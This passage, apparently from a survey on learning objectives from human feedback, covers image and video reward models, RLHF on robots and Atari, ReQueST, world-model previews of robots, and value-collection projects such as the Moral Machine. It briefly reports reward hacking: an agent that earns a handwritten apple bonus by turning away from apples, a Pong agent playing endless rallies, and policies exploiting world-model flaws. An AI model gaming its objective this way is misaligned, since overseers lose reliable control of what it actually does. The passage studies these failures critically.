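Image generators offer a similar choice. *ImageReward* (2023) used a reward model both to pick the best of 64 generated images and to tune the generator itself. On prompts from real users, people preferred the picked images to the original generator's in 73% of comparisons, and preferred the tuned generator's images to the original's in 58%. Picking did better here, but it requires generating 64 images for each one used. Both methods favour whatever the reward model scores highly, including images it wrongly rates well.

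### Robots and Atari games in 2017

Researchers had trained systems on people's rankings before 2017, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues applied the method to eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The system never received the true score. For most tasks, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared clips. The system learned from 700 human comparisons on each robotics task and 5,500 on each game.

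On the robot tasks, a system trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the program that always answered correctly, the system did slightly better than the one trained on the true reward. On the Ant robot task, human feedback clearly worked better than the program's, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright. But each human result on the robot tasks came from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

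The Atari results were more mixed. On most games, human feedback did about as well as the same number of answers from the program, or slightly worse. On Breakout and Space Invaders the system improved a good deal, but even with the program's answers it never matched the results of learning from the true score. On Enduro, a racing game, human feedback did better than the program's answers, because people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car. On Qbert the system never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, and the researchers suggest this is because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge.

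Another failure came from collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the reward model sometimes learned only part of the goal from these early clips. The system then learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

The team also taught the system behaviours for which no true score existed. It took 900 comparisons to teach the backflip, 800 to teach a robot called Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to stay level with other traffic. The researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged the results by eye, so these are demonstrations more than measurements.

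The standard robot tasks penalise large torques (twisting forces at the joints). The researchers removed this penalty because viewers can't see torques in a clip. That made the comparison with human feedback fairer, but a real robot can strain its motors even when the strain doesn't show on video.

The feedback was cheap. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25.

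### Image and video reward models now

Researchers now train reward models on hundreds of thousands of comparisons between generated images. They usually test such a model by counting how often it gives the higher score to the picture that people preferred, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

How often a reward model agrees with people depends heavily on the test. *HPSv3* (2025) reports a model that agreed with people on 76.9% of pairs in its own test set, 85.4% in an older one and 66.8% in a third. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that the model's successor reached 86.7% on the first of these. Reward models trained on old pictures get worse at telling good images from very good ones as image generators improve, and the newer paper addresses this problem.

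To build a new dataset, the researchers had two automated judges check every human comparison and discarded the answers that both judges disagreed with. This cut the comparisons of beauty from 164,000 to 117,000. The filter must have removed some careless answers, but because one of the judges was HPSv3, an older model, it would also remove sincere preferences that HPSv3 had failed to learn. The test pairs came from the same filtered data, so the new model's 79.1% agreement on beauty is probably too high.

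Reward models can also fail to match the judgements of a particular group. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested four reward models on 500 pairs of images from a Southeast Asian dataset. The best agreed with the human ratings 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The ratings were averages over several categories, so they may have measured something other than general appeal. Even so, a city that used one of these models without adapting it would have little reason to think it captured local taste. Individual taste is even harder to predict. Bethi and colleagues could predict five raters' average score for a painting much better than any one rater's score, even when they trained a model on that rater alone.

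For video, *SoliReward* (2025) reached about 80% agreement with people on whether bodies and movements looked physically possible. In a more revealing test, *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) changed one feature of a video at a time and checked whether reward models preferred the original, using 8,000 pairs. The best of nine reward models was right 73.3% of the time on average, while people were right on 96.4% of a smaller sample.

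The gap was widest when the researchers cut a video into six segments and shuffled them. People always preferred the original, but the best reward model did so only 60.8% of the time, and six of the nine did no better than chance. Giving the best model more frames raised its score to only 66.1%. Its rankings on existing benchmarks did not reveal this weakness. In one benchmark, knowing which generator made each video was enough to predict 74.1% of people's choices, so a reward model could score well by recognising the better generator. The failure on shuffled videos matters for any objective that concerns a stretch of history, because judging how a future unfolds requires telling whether events happen in the right order.

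Li and colleagues also trained a reward model on 160,000 of these altered pairs without asking anyone to compare them. On one benchmark it scored 3.8 points higher than a model trained on a larger set of human judgements. This works because almost everyone agrees that a stuttering video is worse than a smooth one. The same method couldn't settle whether a square should have a market or a lawn, because people disagree about which is better.

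Reward models for worlds that a viewer can move through are only starting to get tests of this kind. *WorldReward* (2026) provides 760 pairs of videos in which the camera follows the same path through a generated scene. Three people judged each pair, voting separately on appearance, motion and whether the camera followed its instructions. These videos are the closest existing thing to Hibbard's tours, but people judge how well the program drew the world, not whether they would want to live there.

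### Automated judges

A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text, can compare two images without special training. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) measured how often several such models agreed with people about generated images, and whether a rubric (a written list of criteria) increased that agreement. The models wrote the criteria themselves from a few examples of human choices.

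| Judge | Agreement on HPSv3's test set | Agreement on MM-RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 with rubric | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with rubric | 78.3% | 78.9% |

The specialised reward model did well on the test that came with its training data and much worse on the other test. The general models performed more consistently across the two. A rubric also lets people read the criteria and object to them, which they can't do with a score alone. But even the best judge disagreed with people on about one pair in five.

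In robotics, automated judges often replace people in the Bradley-Terry procedure. *R2S-Eval* (2026) has a vision-language model compare pairs of robot videos, and uses the wins to rank the programs that control the robots. Because such judges make mistakes, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) recommends replacing the logarithmic loss with the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the judge's answer. This difference never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic loss grows without limit when a confident prediction disagrees with a wrong answer.

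Automated judges can agree closely with people when the question is narrow. In *R³* (2026), three automated judges matched the majority of three human annotators on 90 to 93 of 100 cases in a matching task. Individual annotators matched that majority on 94.7 cases on average, but this figure is inflated because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) describes a specialised judge of robot videos that ranked pairs the same way people did 87.6% of the time, a result based on only 50 annotated videos.

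*TrustRoboReward* (2026) notes that an automated judge's scores also frequently disagree with its own comparisons, and that the comparisons match people's judgements better. The general models that Li and colleagues tested were hardly better than specialised ones at noticing shuffled video. GPT-4.1 was right 58.9% of the time, but it is now an old model and received only eight frames per clip, so newer judges may do better.

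The results justify using automated judges to extend human judgements to more pictures of a familiar kind, but not to replace human judges altogether. An automated judge can predict what people typically prefer, but it can't determine what the residents of a particular neighbourhood want if nobody has asked them.

### What the interface contributes

Shi divides the collection of human feedback into five stages. The system first samples some of its outputs, transforms them into a form people can understand, and displays them. People then explore and compare them, and finally give feedback. The 2017 interface was very simple, with two clips and one key for each possible answer.

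Shi illustrates the scheme with two studies that Shi co-wrote. In the first, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), people compare whole groups of clips. A program sorts a simulated robot's behaviours by similarity and draws them as a branching circular chart. The user selects two branches, watches the clips side by side, moves any that don't belong, and says which group is better. A single choice therefore yields many pairwise comparisons.

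Ten people who work with reinforcement learning tried the group and single-pair interfaces for 21 minutes each. They gave 86.7% more preferences with groups, and 10.8% of those preferences contradicted the task's true reward, compared with 12.8% for single pairs. The robots that learned from groups also scored higher on average, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The paper's headline figure, a 69.34% improvement in the robots' performance, comes from simulated users. When every simulated user gave the same number of preferences, most of the advantage over single pairs disappeared, so the benefit seems to come largely from collecting more preferences.

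The extra answers took more effort. Participants rated the group interface as harder to use, and one who got excellent results with it still found it more mentally demanding. In a later summary, Shi credits the interface with reducing mental load, which is hard to reconcile with those comments. The interface works best with fewer than 200 behaviours at a time and with well-trained users, so it is a doubtful choice for a public consultation.

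The second study concerns text, but its method could apply to pictures. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) splits two long chatbot answers into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws links between similar claims. Among 160 online participants, accuracy rose by about 5%, and by 6.4% when people were unsure, though each comparison took 18 seconds longer. Accuracy meant agreement with the most popular choice in an existing dataset, so someone with an unusual but sincere preference would count as wrong.

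The software decides what to fade, so it influences what people treat as important. Shi and colleagues also say that the design doesn't suit judgements about the tone, style or coherence of a text as a whole. A version for town squares could list the trees, benches and ramps in each proposal, which might stop people from overlooking a ramp. It would be less useful to a resident judging whether the square feels welcoming, since that depends on how everything looks together.

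## Can people judge behaviour before it happens?

Recorded clips can only show what a system has already done. A driving system that stays on the road produces no clips of cars in ditches, so people can't use clips to teach it that ditches are bad. Letting it crash to get those clips would cause the harm that the feedback is meant to prevent. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that, even in its best run, a standard reinforcement learner in a computer game fell off the edge of a platform more than 900 times before it learned not to.

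The alternative is to show people behaviour that hasn't happened. Reddy and colleagues do this with a method called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". A query is a piece of behaviour for the user to judge.

### How ReQueST works

1. **Learn what can happen.** A program acts at random in the environment. From the recordings, a generative model learns p(τ), which measures how likely a trajectory τ is. It multiplies the probability of the starting state by the probability of each later state, given the state and action before it.
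2. **Invent queries.** The system searches for trajectories that would be useful to ask about and shows them to the user.
3. **Collect labels.** The user labels each transition (a state, an action and the state that follows) as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. **Refit.** The reward model learns from all the labels so far. The system then returns to step 2, until the user is satisfied with what the queries reveal about the model.
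5. **Deploy a planner.** The planner uses the learned models to choose actions in the real environment.

The reward model consists of four neural networks, each of which estimates the probability that a transition is good, neutral or unsafe. The system averages their estimates, multiplies each probability by a fixed reward and adds the results. The researchers chose these rewards, so the user decides which transitions count as unsafe but not how heavily they are penalised. In a simple navigation task, a good transition was worth 1, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −10. In a car racing game, the values were 10, 0 and −1. If the average estimates for a transition are 0.7 for good, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for unsafe, its reward is −0.3 under the navigation values and 6.9 under the racing values.

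### Choosing what to ask about

In step 2, the system looks for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J measures how useful it would be to ask about the trajectory, log p is higher for more likely trajectories, and λ sets how much likelihood counts. Ideally, J would measure how much the user's answer would improve the final agent, but nobody can calculate that for realistic tasks. Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes and generate a separate query for each.

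| What J favours | Reason to ask | Example from the racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the networks | The answer will probably change the model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | The model may be wrong to like this behaviour | The car follows the road and takes a bend |
| Low predicted reward | Unsafe examples are otherwise rare | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
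| Novelty | Nobody has labelled anything similar | The car stands still |

A search for disagreement could find the hard trolley case, where diverting the train would save several people but harm one. After training on easy cases, some networks might have learned to save the most lives and others never to divert harm onto a bystander. Their predictions would differ only in the hard case, which is how the search would find it. But the networks all learn from the same labels and differ only in their random starting values. If all four learned to save the most lives, their predictions would also match in the hard case, and nothing would direct the search to it.

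A lower λ allows stranger queries. Suppose an ordinary clip has a J of 1 and a log p of −2, while a strange one has a J of 3 and a log p of −10. With λ at 0.1, their scores (J + λ log p) are 0.8 and 2, so the system selects the strange clip. With λ at 1, the scores are −1 and −7, so it selects the ordinary one. The two scores are equal when λ is 0.25.

A high λ therefore produces realistic but dull queries, and a low λ produces informative ones that the user may not understand. Residents might see one ordinary town square after another at a high setting, and a square with lampposts growing out of the benches at a low one. When Reddy and colleagues set λ to 0 in the racing game, the search for novelty sent the car towards the white void beyond the edge of the map.

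The best setting varied by task. An intermediate value worked best for recognising handwritten digits, and 0 for navigation. The racing game needed the strictest setting, where every state had to follow from the previous one according to the world model. With looser settings, people would have struggled to interpret the clips.

### Tests with simulated users

In the navigation task, an agent has to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, which collected feedback only on behaviour from the training environment, recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

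The queries also exposed a mistake in the reward model. Early examples showed neutral positions near the start and good ones at the goal, further up and to the right. From these, the model predicted high reward for positions beyond the goal in the same direction. The search for high predicted reward therefore produced queries in the far corner, which the simulated user labelled neutral.

The percentages make these results look stronger than they are. The researchers set up the task so that the comparison methods would rarely encounter the trap, and they call those methods' failure unsurprising. They also wrote the rules of movement by hand. Each query was a single jump from the start to some point on the map, so the simulated user, a program that knew the true rewards, was in effect labelling points. When the starting point stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods.

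The racing game is better evidence because ReQueST used a world model learned from images and did better than the comparison methods without any change in starting conditions. Those methods produced repetitive clips in which the car rarely left the road. Removing the queries with low predicted reward hurt ReQueST most in this game, which supports the idea that people need to see bad behaviour as well as good.

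### Real people in a 3D world

Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with human contractors. The agent had to eat apples by walking up to them on a platform without walls. Two apples lay in the open, and a third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button.

Twenty contractors explored the platform for eight hours each, with instructions to stay away from the edge. Their recordings trained the world model. This replaced the original method's random exploration, which could itself be dangerous outside a game.

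A contractor then watched clips generated by the world model and drew a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to its lowest value when the agent got too close to the edge. The first round covered 500 clips of random behaviour, and the second covered 200 clips that the reward model predicted to be very good or very bad. One contractor worked on each round, and the two rounds took ten hours in total. In the game itself, the planner compared 128 courses of action, carried out the first half of the best one, and planned again.

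The agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off the edge in about half of its attempts, while the standard reinforcement learner ate all three. But ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer safety violations than standard training, and all of them came from contractors' slips while exploring. Removing the recordings that contained slips made no significant difference to the agent's safety. People could warn the agent about the edge even when the world model's training data contained no falls, because they could see the agent getting close to it.

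Whether people can judge dangerous behaviour before it happens depends on whether there are warning signs. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the robot lets go, so there may be no clip of a nearly dropped cup for people to give a low rating.

In a second version of the game, the distance between two red blocks encoded a standard agent's reward. That agent pushed the blocks apart and barely learned to eat apples. ReQueST's agent could do the task because its reward came from the contractors' curves, which were also lower when the agent touched the blocks. It still touched the blocks sometimes, especially on small platforms where they were hard to avoid.

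Here, agents that learned from the original labels of good, neutral and unsafe barely managed to eat one apple. Only about ten of the first 500 clips showed an agent eating an apple, so the "good" label was too rare to learn from. The curves avoided this by rewarding agents for getting closer to an apple, but they also made standing beside an apple forever the best strategy.

The researchers added a handwritten bonus to fix this. The agent earned 100 points if its predicted reward rose to 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 within 15 steps, which was meant to show that it had eaten an apple. Sometimes the agent collected the bonus without eating the apple, by walking up to it and turning sharply away, then turned back and did it again. The objective was therefore only partly learned from people, and the agent could exploit the handwritten part, as often happens with handwritten rules.

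The predictions were also poor. Apples flickered in and out of view as the agent moved, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. The predicted rewards fluctuated with the apples. The researchers suspect that poor predictions caused most of the reward model's mistakes, though they don't rule out inconsistent curves as a cause.

Contractors had instructions to give 0 to any video too blurry to follow and to ignore an apple that was only partly visible. The instructions were reasonable, but they meant a blurred apple could get the same score as a blank wall. A badly blurred view of the edge would also get 0, although a clear view would get the lowest possible score.

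The researchers wanted to check the finished agent by running it inside the world model, but the model was not accurate enough. They also chose some of the reward model's settings by testing agents in the actual game. For a self-driving car, the same tests would take place on real roads, which would defeat the purpose of judging behaviour before it happens.

### Letting the user drive

In ReQueST, the user has to wait while a slow search generates each new set of queries. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, DROPJ, in which the user generates the behaviour instead. The user drives for a few minutes inside a learned simulator of a racing game, where crashes do no damage, and then compares pairs of clips from those drives.

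In tests with real users, DROPJ took much less computing time than other ways of generating clips, and it sometimes led to better driving. But people visit only the situations they think of. DROPJ also leaves out ReQueST's search for behaviour that the reward model scores too highly, which was one of the better reasons for inventing queries.

DROPJ's users also say why they prefer a clip. In the simplest version, a preference might be labelled 1 if the rejected clip was unsafe and 0.75 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, training on a label of 0.75 moves the difference in reward towards ln 3 (about 1.1), while a label of 1 keeps increasing it. The reasons therefore give some information about how much a choice matters, which plain comparisons leave out.

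This would help the resident who needs a ramp, but not enough. With plain comparisons, benches with backs led by 2.9 in fitted reward and the ramp led by 0.2. If that resident's choice counts as 1 and everyone else's as 0.75, the benches' lead falls to about 1.0, but the ramp's stays at 0.2. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that giving safety reasons can make the deployed agent safer in the respects users mention, but sometimes worsens its performance or other aspects of safety.

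### Previewing robots on video

Video generators have improved greatly since 2022, and robotics teams now use them as world models. Their main use is testing policies, the programs that choose a robot's movements, because trials on real robots are slow and expensive. The world model takes a picture of the scene and the policy's actions, and generates a video of what it predicts will happen. A person or a vision-language model then judges whether the robot succeeded. An early system, described in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), imitated arm movements well but struggled to show realistic contact with objects. It still ranked policies in the right order.

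Researchers usually measure accuracy by the correlation between predicted and real success rates. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that predictions can be useful for ranking policies even when the predicted rates don't match the real ones. For example, suppose three policies really succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time and the world model predicts 10%, 20% and 30%. The correlation is 1, although every prediction is half the real rate.

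*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from a Google DeepMind team, compared a world model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The team tested eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks, and people judged the eight-second videos the model generated. The model ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. The team also changed the scenes, for instance by adding soft toys or unfamiliar objects for the robot to handle. For one policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86, and the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success the most.

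Agreement is similar or better in other systems. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 across a varied set of policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions, with GPT-5 judging the videos. Plain differences in quality between policies can easily inflate a correlation based on only six, but 540 matched trials are more than most of these studies have.

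The DeepMind team also used the videos to look for unsafe behaviour. In one video, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it was told to close a laptop and closed it on a pair of scissors. The researchers recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. This is direct evidence that people can sometimes see a harmful action before it happens. But these are chosen examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often the videos raise false alarms or miss real dangers.

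Even a world model's rankings of policies can be wrong. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models ranked two robot policies in the wrong order when they generated video in two processing steps instead of ten. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a new one that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the model. An improving system would reach such situations or exploit such flaws.

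### When a wrong prediction looks like success

World models often make robots look more successful than they are. *MiraBench*, a 2026 test of robot world models, includes a case in which a real robot failed to lift a milk carton but the generated video showed a clean lift. The model had learned mostly from successful attempts, so it generated a success. In a small comparison, *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both world models it tested made tasks look too easy. The DeepMind system's predictions, however, made robots look less successful than they were.

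Better training can reduce these errors. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing world models showed failed grasps as successful. Its own model reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although the researchers checked it against a conventional simulator, not real robots.

Making a model less optimistic does not necessarily make it more accurate. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), researchers labelled every robot attempt in a set as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. The model became less optimistic, but it was much worse at telling real successes from failures than a model trained with the researchers' repair method. That method did not clearly improve control of the robot.

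How much a wrong prediction damages the objective depends on what the person's approval applies to. Suppose a video wrongly predicts that a loose grip will lift the milk carton, and the viewer approves. If the reward model scores only the result, it correctly learns that a lifted carton is good. The robot may still choose the loose grip and drop the carton, but a better world model would correct that without anyone judging the video again.

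If the approval applies to the movement, the robot wrongly learns that a loose grip is good. In *Ctrl-World* (2025), people label generated videos as successes or failures, and the researchers train the policy on the videos labelled successful. A false success would teach the robot movements that don't work. Improving the world model afterwards would not undo this, so someone would have to find the bad judgement and retrain the policy.

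A world model that is good enough for testing may be less useful for training. In *DexTouch-WM* (2026), one policy scored 0.731 on real tasks when trained only on real recordings, and 0.694 when half of the recordings were generated. The effect varied between policies and tasks, even when the world models performed similarly as evaluators.

Longer predictions also give errors more chances to accumulate. If each short piece of a video had an independent 95% chance of being right, all the pieces in a ten-piece video would be right only about 60% of the time. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate how unreliable each eight-frame piece is, and adjusts the robot's reward accordingly. The separate model learns this by comparing generated videos with recordings of the same actions, including failed attempts.

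People could also help to correct the world model, if researchers ask them a different question. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes two clips of a maze. In one, the agent reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and in the other it takes seven steps to go round. Someone asked which performance is better may choose the shortcut and so reward an impossible action, but would probably choose the longer route if asked which clip is more realistic. The method uses the answers about realism in the Bradley-Terry model, but replaces each clip's reward with the probability that the world model gives the clip. Training then changes the world model's predictions instead of the objective.

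A model learning a simple world from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match what it could learn from 1,000 real transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer answers when the questions focused on places where its predictions were uncertain. With 1,600 answers, accuracy in a ten-by-ten maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. But a program that knew the correct transitions supplied all the answers, so the experiments do not measure how well people would answer.

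People would probably do well with mazes, because everyone knows that walls are solid. The milk carton is harder to judge, because the false video had no visible flaw and a viewer asked about realism would have had little reason to reject it. Someone would have to try the grip on a real carton to find out that it was too weak.

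## What has been tried with people's social and moral values?

An AI system has little to rely on except people's judgements when deciding whether a car should hit one person to spare another, or whether a public square feels welcoming. These questions can't be tested the way a robot's grip can, by seeing whether it lifts a real milk carton. Several projects have used pictures to collect such judgements, from as few as six doctoral students to as many as millions of website visitors.

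### Crash dilemmas for driverless cars

The largest attempt is the Moral Machine, a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Visitors saw two drawings of a driverless car in an unavoidable accident. One showed who would die if the car stayed on course, and the other who would die if it swerved. The site asked "What should the self-driving car do?" and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. They could also open a written description of the characters.

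The drawings differed in nine features. Five concerned who the characters were: human or pet, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, and of high or low social status. The others were how many characters there were, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the car had to swerve to save them, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Most dilemmas came from a pool of about 26 million, so a visitor would almost never see the same one twice. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one, although visitors only judged whole scenes. For age, for example, they subtracted the probability that visitors spared old characters from the probability that they spared young ones, averaging over the other features.

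Awad and colleagues collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for the young than for the old, so visitors choosing between them spared the young about three times in four. Visitors also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. Like the rewards in a Bradley-Terry model, these figures measure how reliably people chose, not how much they cared.

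The researchers grouped 130 countries by their preferences and found three broad clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The same clusters appeared when they counted only visitors who had never opened a written description and so relied on the pictures. Differences in translation therefore don't explain the clusters, but this result doesn't show whether everyone recognised the characters in the drawings, such as the executive.

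The researchers didn't build the answers into a car. They warned policymakers not to treat them as the final word, because the visitors had chosen to take part and did not necessarily represent their countries. The drawings also left out the uncertainty a real car would face, since every character's age and identity was known and every death was certain.

### The answer visitors could not give

In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed that driverless cars should make no distinctions based on personal features such as age. The Moral Machine's results conflict with this proposal, but visitors who agreed with it had no way to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the format of the dilemmas produced the apparent preference for treating lives unequally. According to *How morally egalitarian are we?*, in the science magazine Cosmos,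 they add that the result contradicts a well-documented preference for equal treatment, which is also expressed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In their own studies, many people chose equal treatment when given the option.

The Moral Machine researchers replied that this was an important point and accepted that how researchers measure preferences can affect the results. They said they had originally aimed to tell policymakers what citizens prefer when a car cannot save everyone but can choose whom to save.

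Both sets of answers may be sincere. Many people would probably save the child if they had to pick, but would prefer a car that doesn't take age into account. It's less likely that people who wanted equal treatment clicked at random when the site forced them to choose. If half the visitors had done that, the other half would have had to spare the young 99% of the time to produce a gap of 0.49. But an engineer who trained a car on the forced choices would get a car that discriminates by age, and the data wouldn't show that people objected.

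Adding a third button would reveal the objection but wouldn't fully specify what people want the car to do. "Treat them equally" could mean that the car always stays on course, chooses at random, or counts lives and ignores whose they are, and these rules lead to different deaths. Equal treatment is also hard to draw, because somebody dies in every picture of a crash, and whether the treatment is equal depends on how the car decides.

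### Residents judge pictures of public space

The Montréal project let residents help decide what the questions should be about. *LIVS* describes six early workshops in which researchers projected 16 images of existing public spaces, two at a time, and asked 28 participants to describe their reactions. This produced 634 concepts, such as lighting, seating and signs in several languages. Participants merged and ranked them until six criteria remained: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

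Eighteen participants then compared pairs of generated images. For each pair they saw three of the six criteria and rated the images on at least one of them, using a slider that ran from −1 (strongly prefer the left image) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (strongly prefer the right). The researchers had tried showing all six criteria at once, but people found this difficult, and the extra sliders left less room for the images.

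The team used the answers to tune Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, with direct preference optimisation. This method adjusts the generator without a separate reward model, making it more likely to produce the preferred image of each pair and less likely to produce the other. It requires one winner and one loser per pair, so the team reduced each person's slider ratings to a majority vote across the criteria.

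The vote ignores how far a resident moves each slider, which can change the result. Suppose she slightly prefers the right-hand square for comfort and invitingness, and puts both sliders at +0.1. But that square has steps and no ramp, so she can't enter it and puts accessibility at −1. Her sliders add up to −0.8, which favours the left-hand square, yet the right-hand square wins the vote by two to one. The generator then learns to draw more squares like the right-hand one.

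Residents preferred the tuned generator overall, though many of their answers were neutral. It improved most on comfort and invitingness, the criteria with the most training data. Its images had clearer walkways and more seating, but they did not consistently include ramps, tactile paving or multilingual signs. The majority vote may have contributed to these omissions, but the generator may also be bad at drawing such details.

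Most of the residents who judged the result had helped define the criteria. Two who joined after the workshops showed no clear preference for the tuned generator, and the researchers suggest this may be because they missed the earlier discussions. If so, the tuning may suit the people who took part better than it suits Montréal as a whole, but two people are far too few to tell.

Mushkani reads the neutral answers as a sign of contested values, but images made from human-written prompts got fewer neutral answers than images made from prompts by the language model GPT-4o. In interviews, some participants said that subtle or symbolic elements weren't always noticeable. So at least some of the neutral answers seem to come from the pictures rather than the residents' values.

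### Teaching a program what respect means

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, tried to learn each person's values separately. They asked 21 people at their university to judge whether a simulated farm worker behaved respectfully. The farm was a small grid divided into four orchards, each with its own worker, with apples and rubbish scattered around. Participants watched one worker's behaviour and discussed it with a program.

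1. **Varied examples.** The program sorts more than 1,000 trajectories into groups by similarity and shows one from each group. The participant says in one to three sentences whether the worker is respectful, and why.
2. **Reflection.** A language model guesses what the participant's judgements depend on, such as whether the worker stays in its own orchard. It also suggests other things to consider, such as whether the worker steals apples. The participant accepts or rejects these ideas and can explain the examples again.
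3. **Hard cases.** The program asks about the trajectory it is least sure of. If it gives "respectful" a probability of 0.55 and "not respectful" 0.45, its confidence is only 0.1.
4. **Scoring.** The language model receives the whole conversation and a new trajectory, and answers 1 if the behaviour fits this person's idea of respect and 0 if it doesn't.

The reward model is therefore a language model given a record of a conversation. A later version of the study, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), calls this a "verbal reward model". People judged pictures, but the model read each trajectory as letters on a grid, because the vision-language models the researchers tried performed poorly on these scenes. Converting the scene to text loses little when it contains only a few squares and apples, but a text version of a town square would leave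 out much of what residents react to.

In a second study, nine people used the same method on Moral Machine dilemmas. Participants in both studies labelled 50 scenarios after their conversation, and the researchers checked how well different models predicted 20 of those labels. For the respect labels, they used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing scores 50%.

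| Model | Respect | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 68% | 65% |
| First explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 labels from one person | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on 30 labels from everyone | 48% | 77% |

The conversation worked best for respect, and it needed far fewer examples than the neural networks. For driverless cars it did much worse than ordinary networks, which received a list of each scene's features. Most people care about the same few features of a crash dilemma, so there is less to discover through conversation. When the researchers gave the networks images instead of feature lists, the individual networks' accuracy fell to 67%, while the shared network's stayed at 77%.

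Blair and colleagues credit reflection with the difference between the first two rows of the table. But the model in the second row was given only what people had said before they reflected, and the researchers tested it on labels people gave afterwards. Several participants said the program's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. A model given only their old idea would predict their new labels less well. The conversation may have given the program better information about people's views, but it may also have shifted those views towards features the program had named.

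The researchers did not train an agent on any of these reward models. They cite earlier work in which agents with more accurate reward models were themselves more accurate. But the model for respect is 68% accurate, so it misjudges about a third of cases, which would give an agent many mistakes to exploit.

### Pictures in interviews and questionnaires

In photo-elicitation, an interviewer asks people to talk about photographs, often ones they took themselves. In *Augmenting Photo Elicitation Methods*, Figoli, Arzberger and colleagues (2025) replaced the photographs with AI-generated images. They asked six doctoral students what well-being meant to them. Each student picked three keywords, and the interviewer put these into a fixed prompt for the image generator Midjourney, which produced four dreamlike pictures. The student described the pictures, connected them to memories and feelings,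 and picked three new keywords. After three rounds, the student looked at all twelve pictures and defined well-being again.

Five of the six students began with physical and mental health, but by the end their definitions had all diverged. One student first described feeling at home in body and mind, but ended with a definition about a whole system of nature, other living beings and community, and "not about one person or about me at all". Pictures that didn't fit were useful too, because students could say what was wrong or missing.

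The researchers encoded the interviews by hand, listing each aspect of well-being that a student mentioned and the detail in a picture that prompted it. They then ranked the aspects by how often they came up, how fully the student developed them and how they connected to other aspects. The ranking is a guide for a researcher reading the interview and doesn't score outcomes. The team didn't train a system on it, although they suggest that such data could eventually help align AI.

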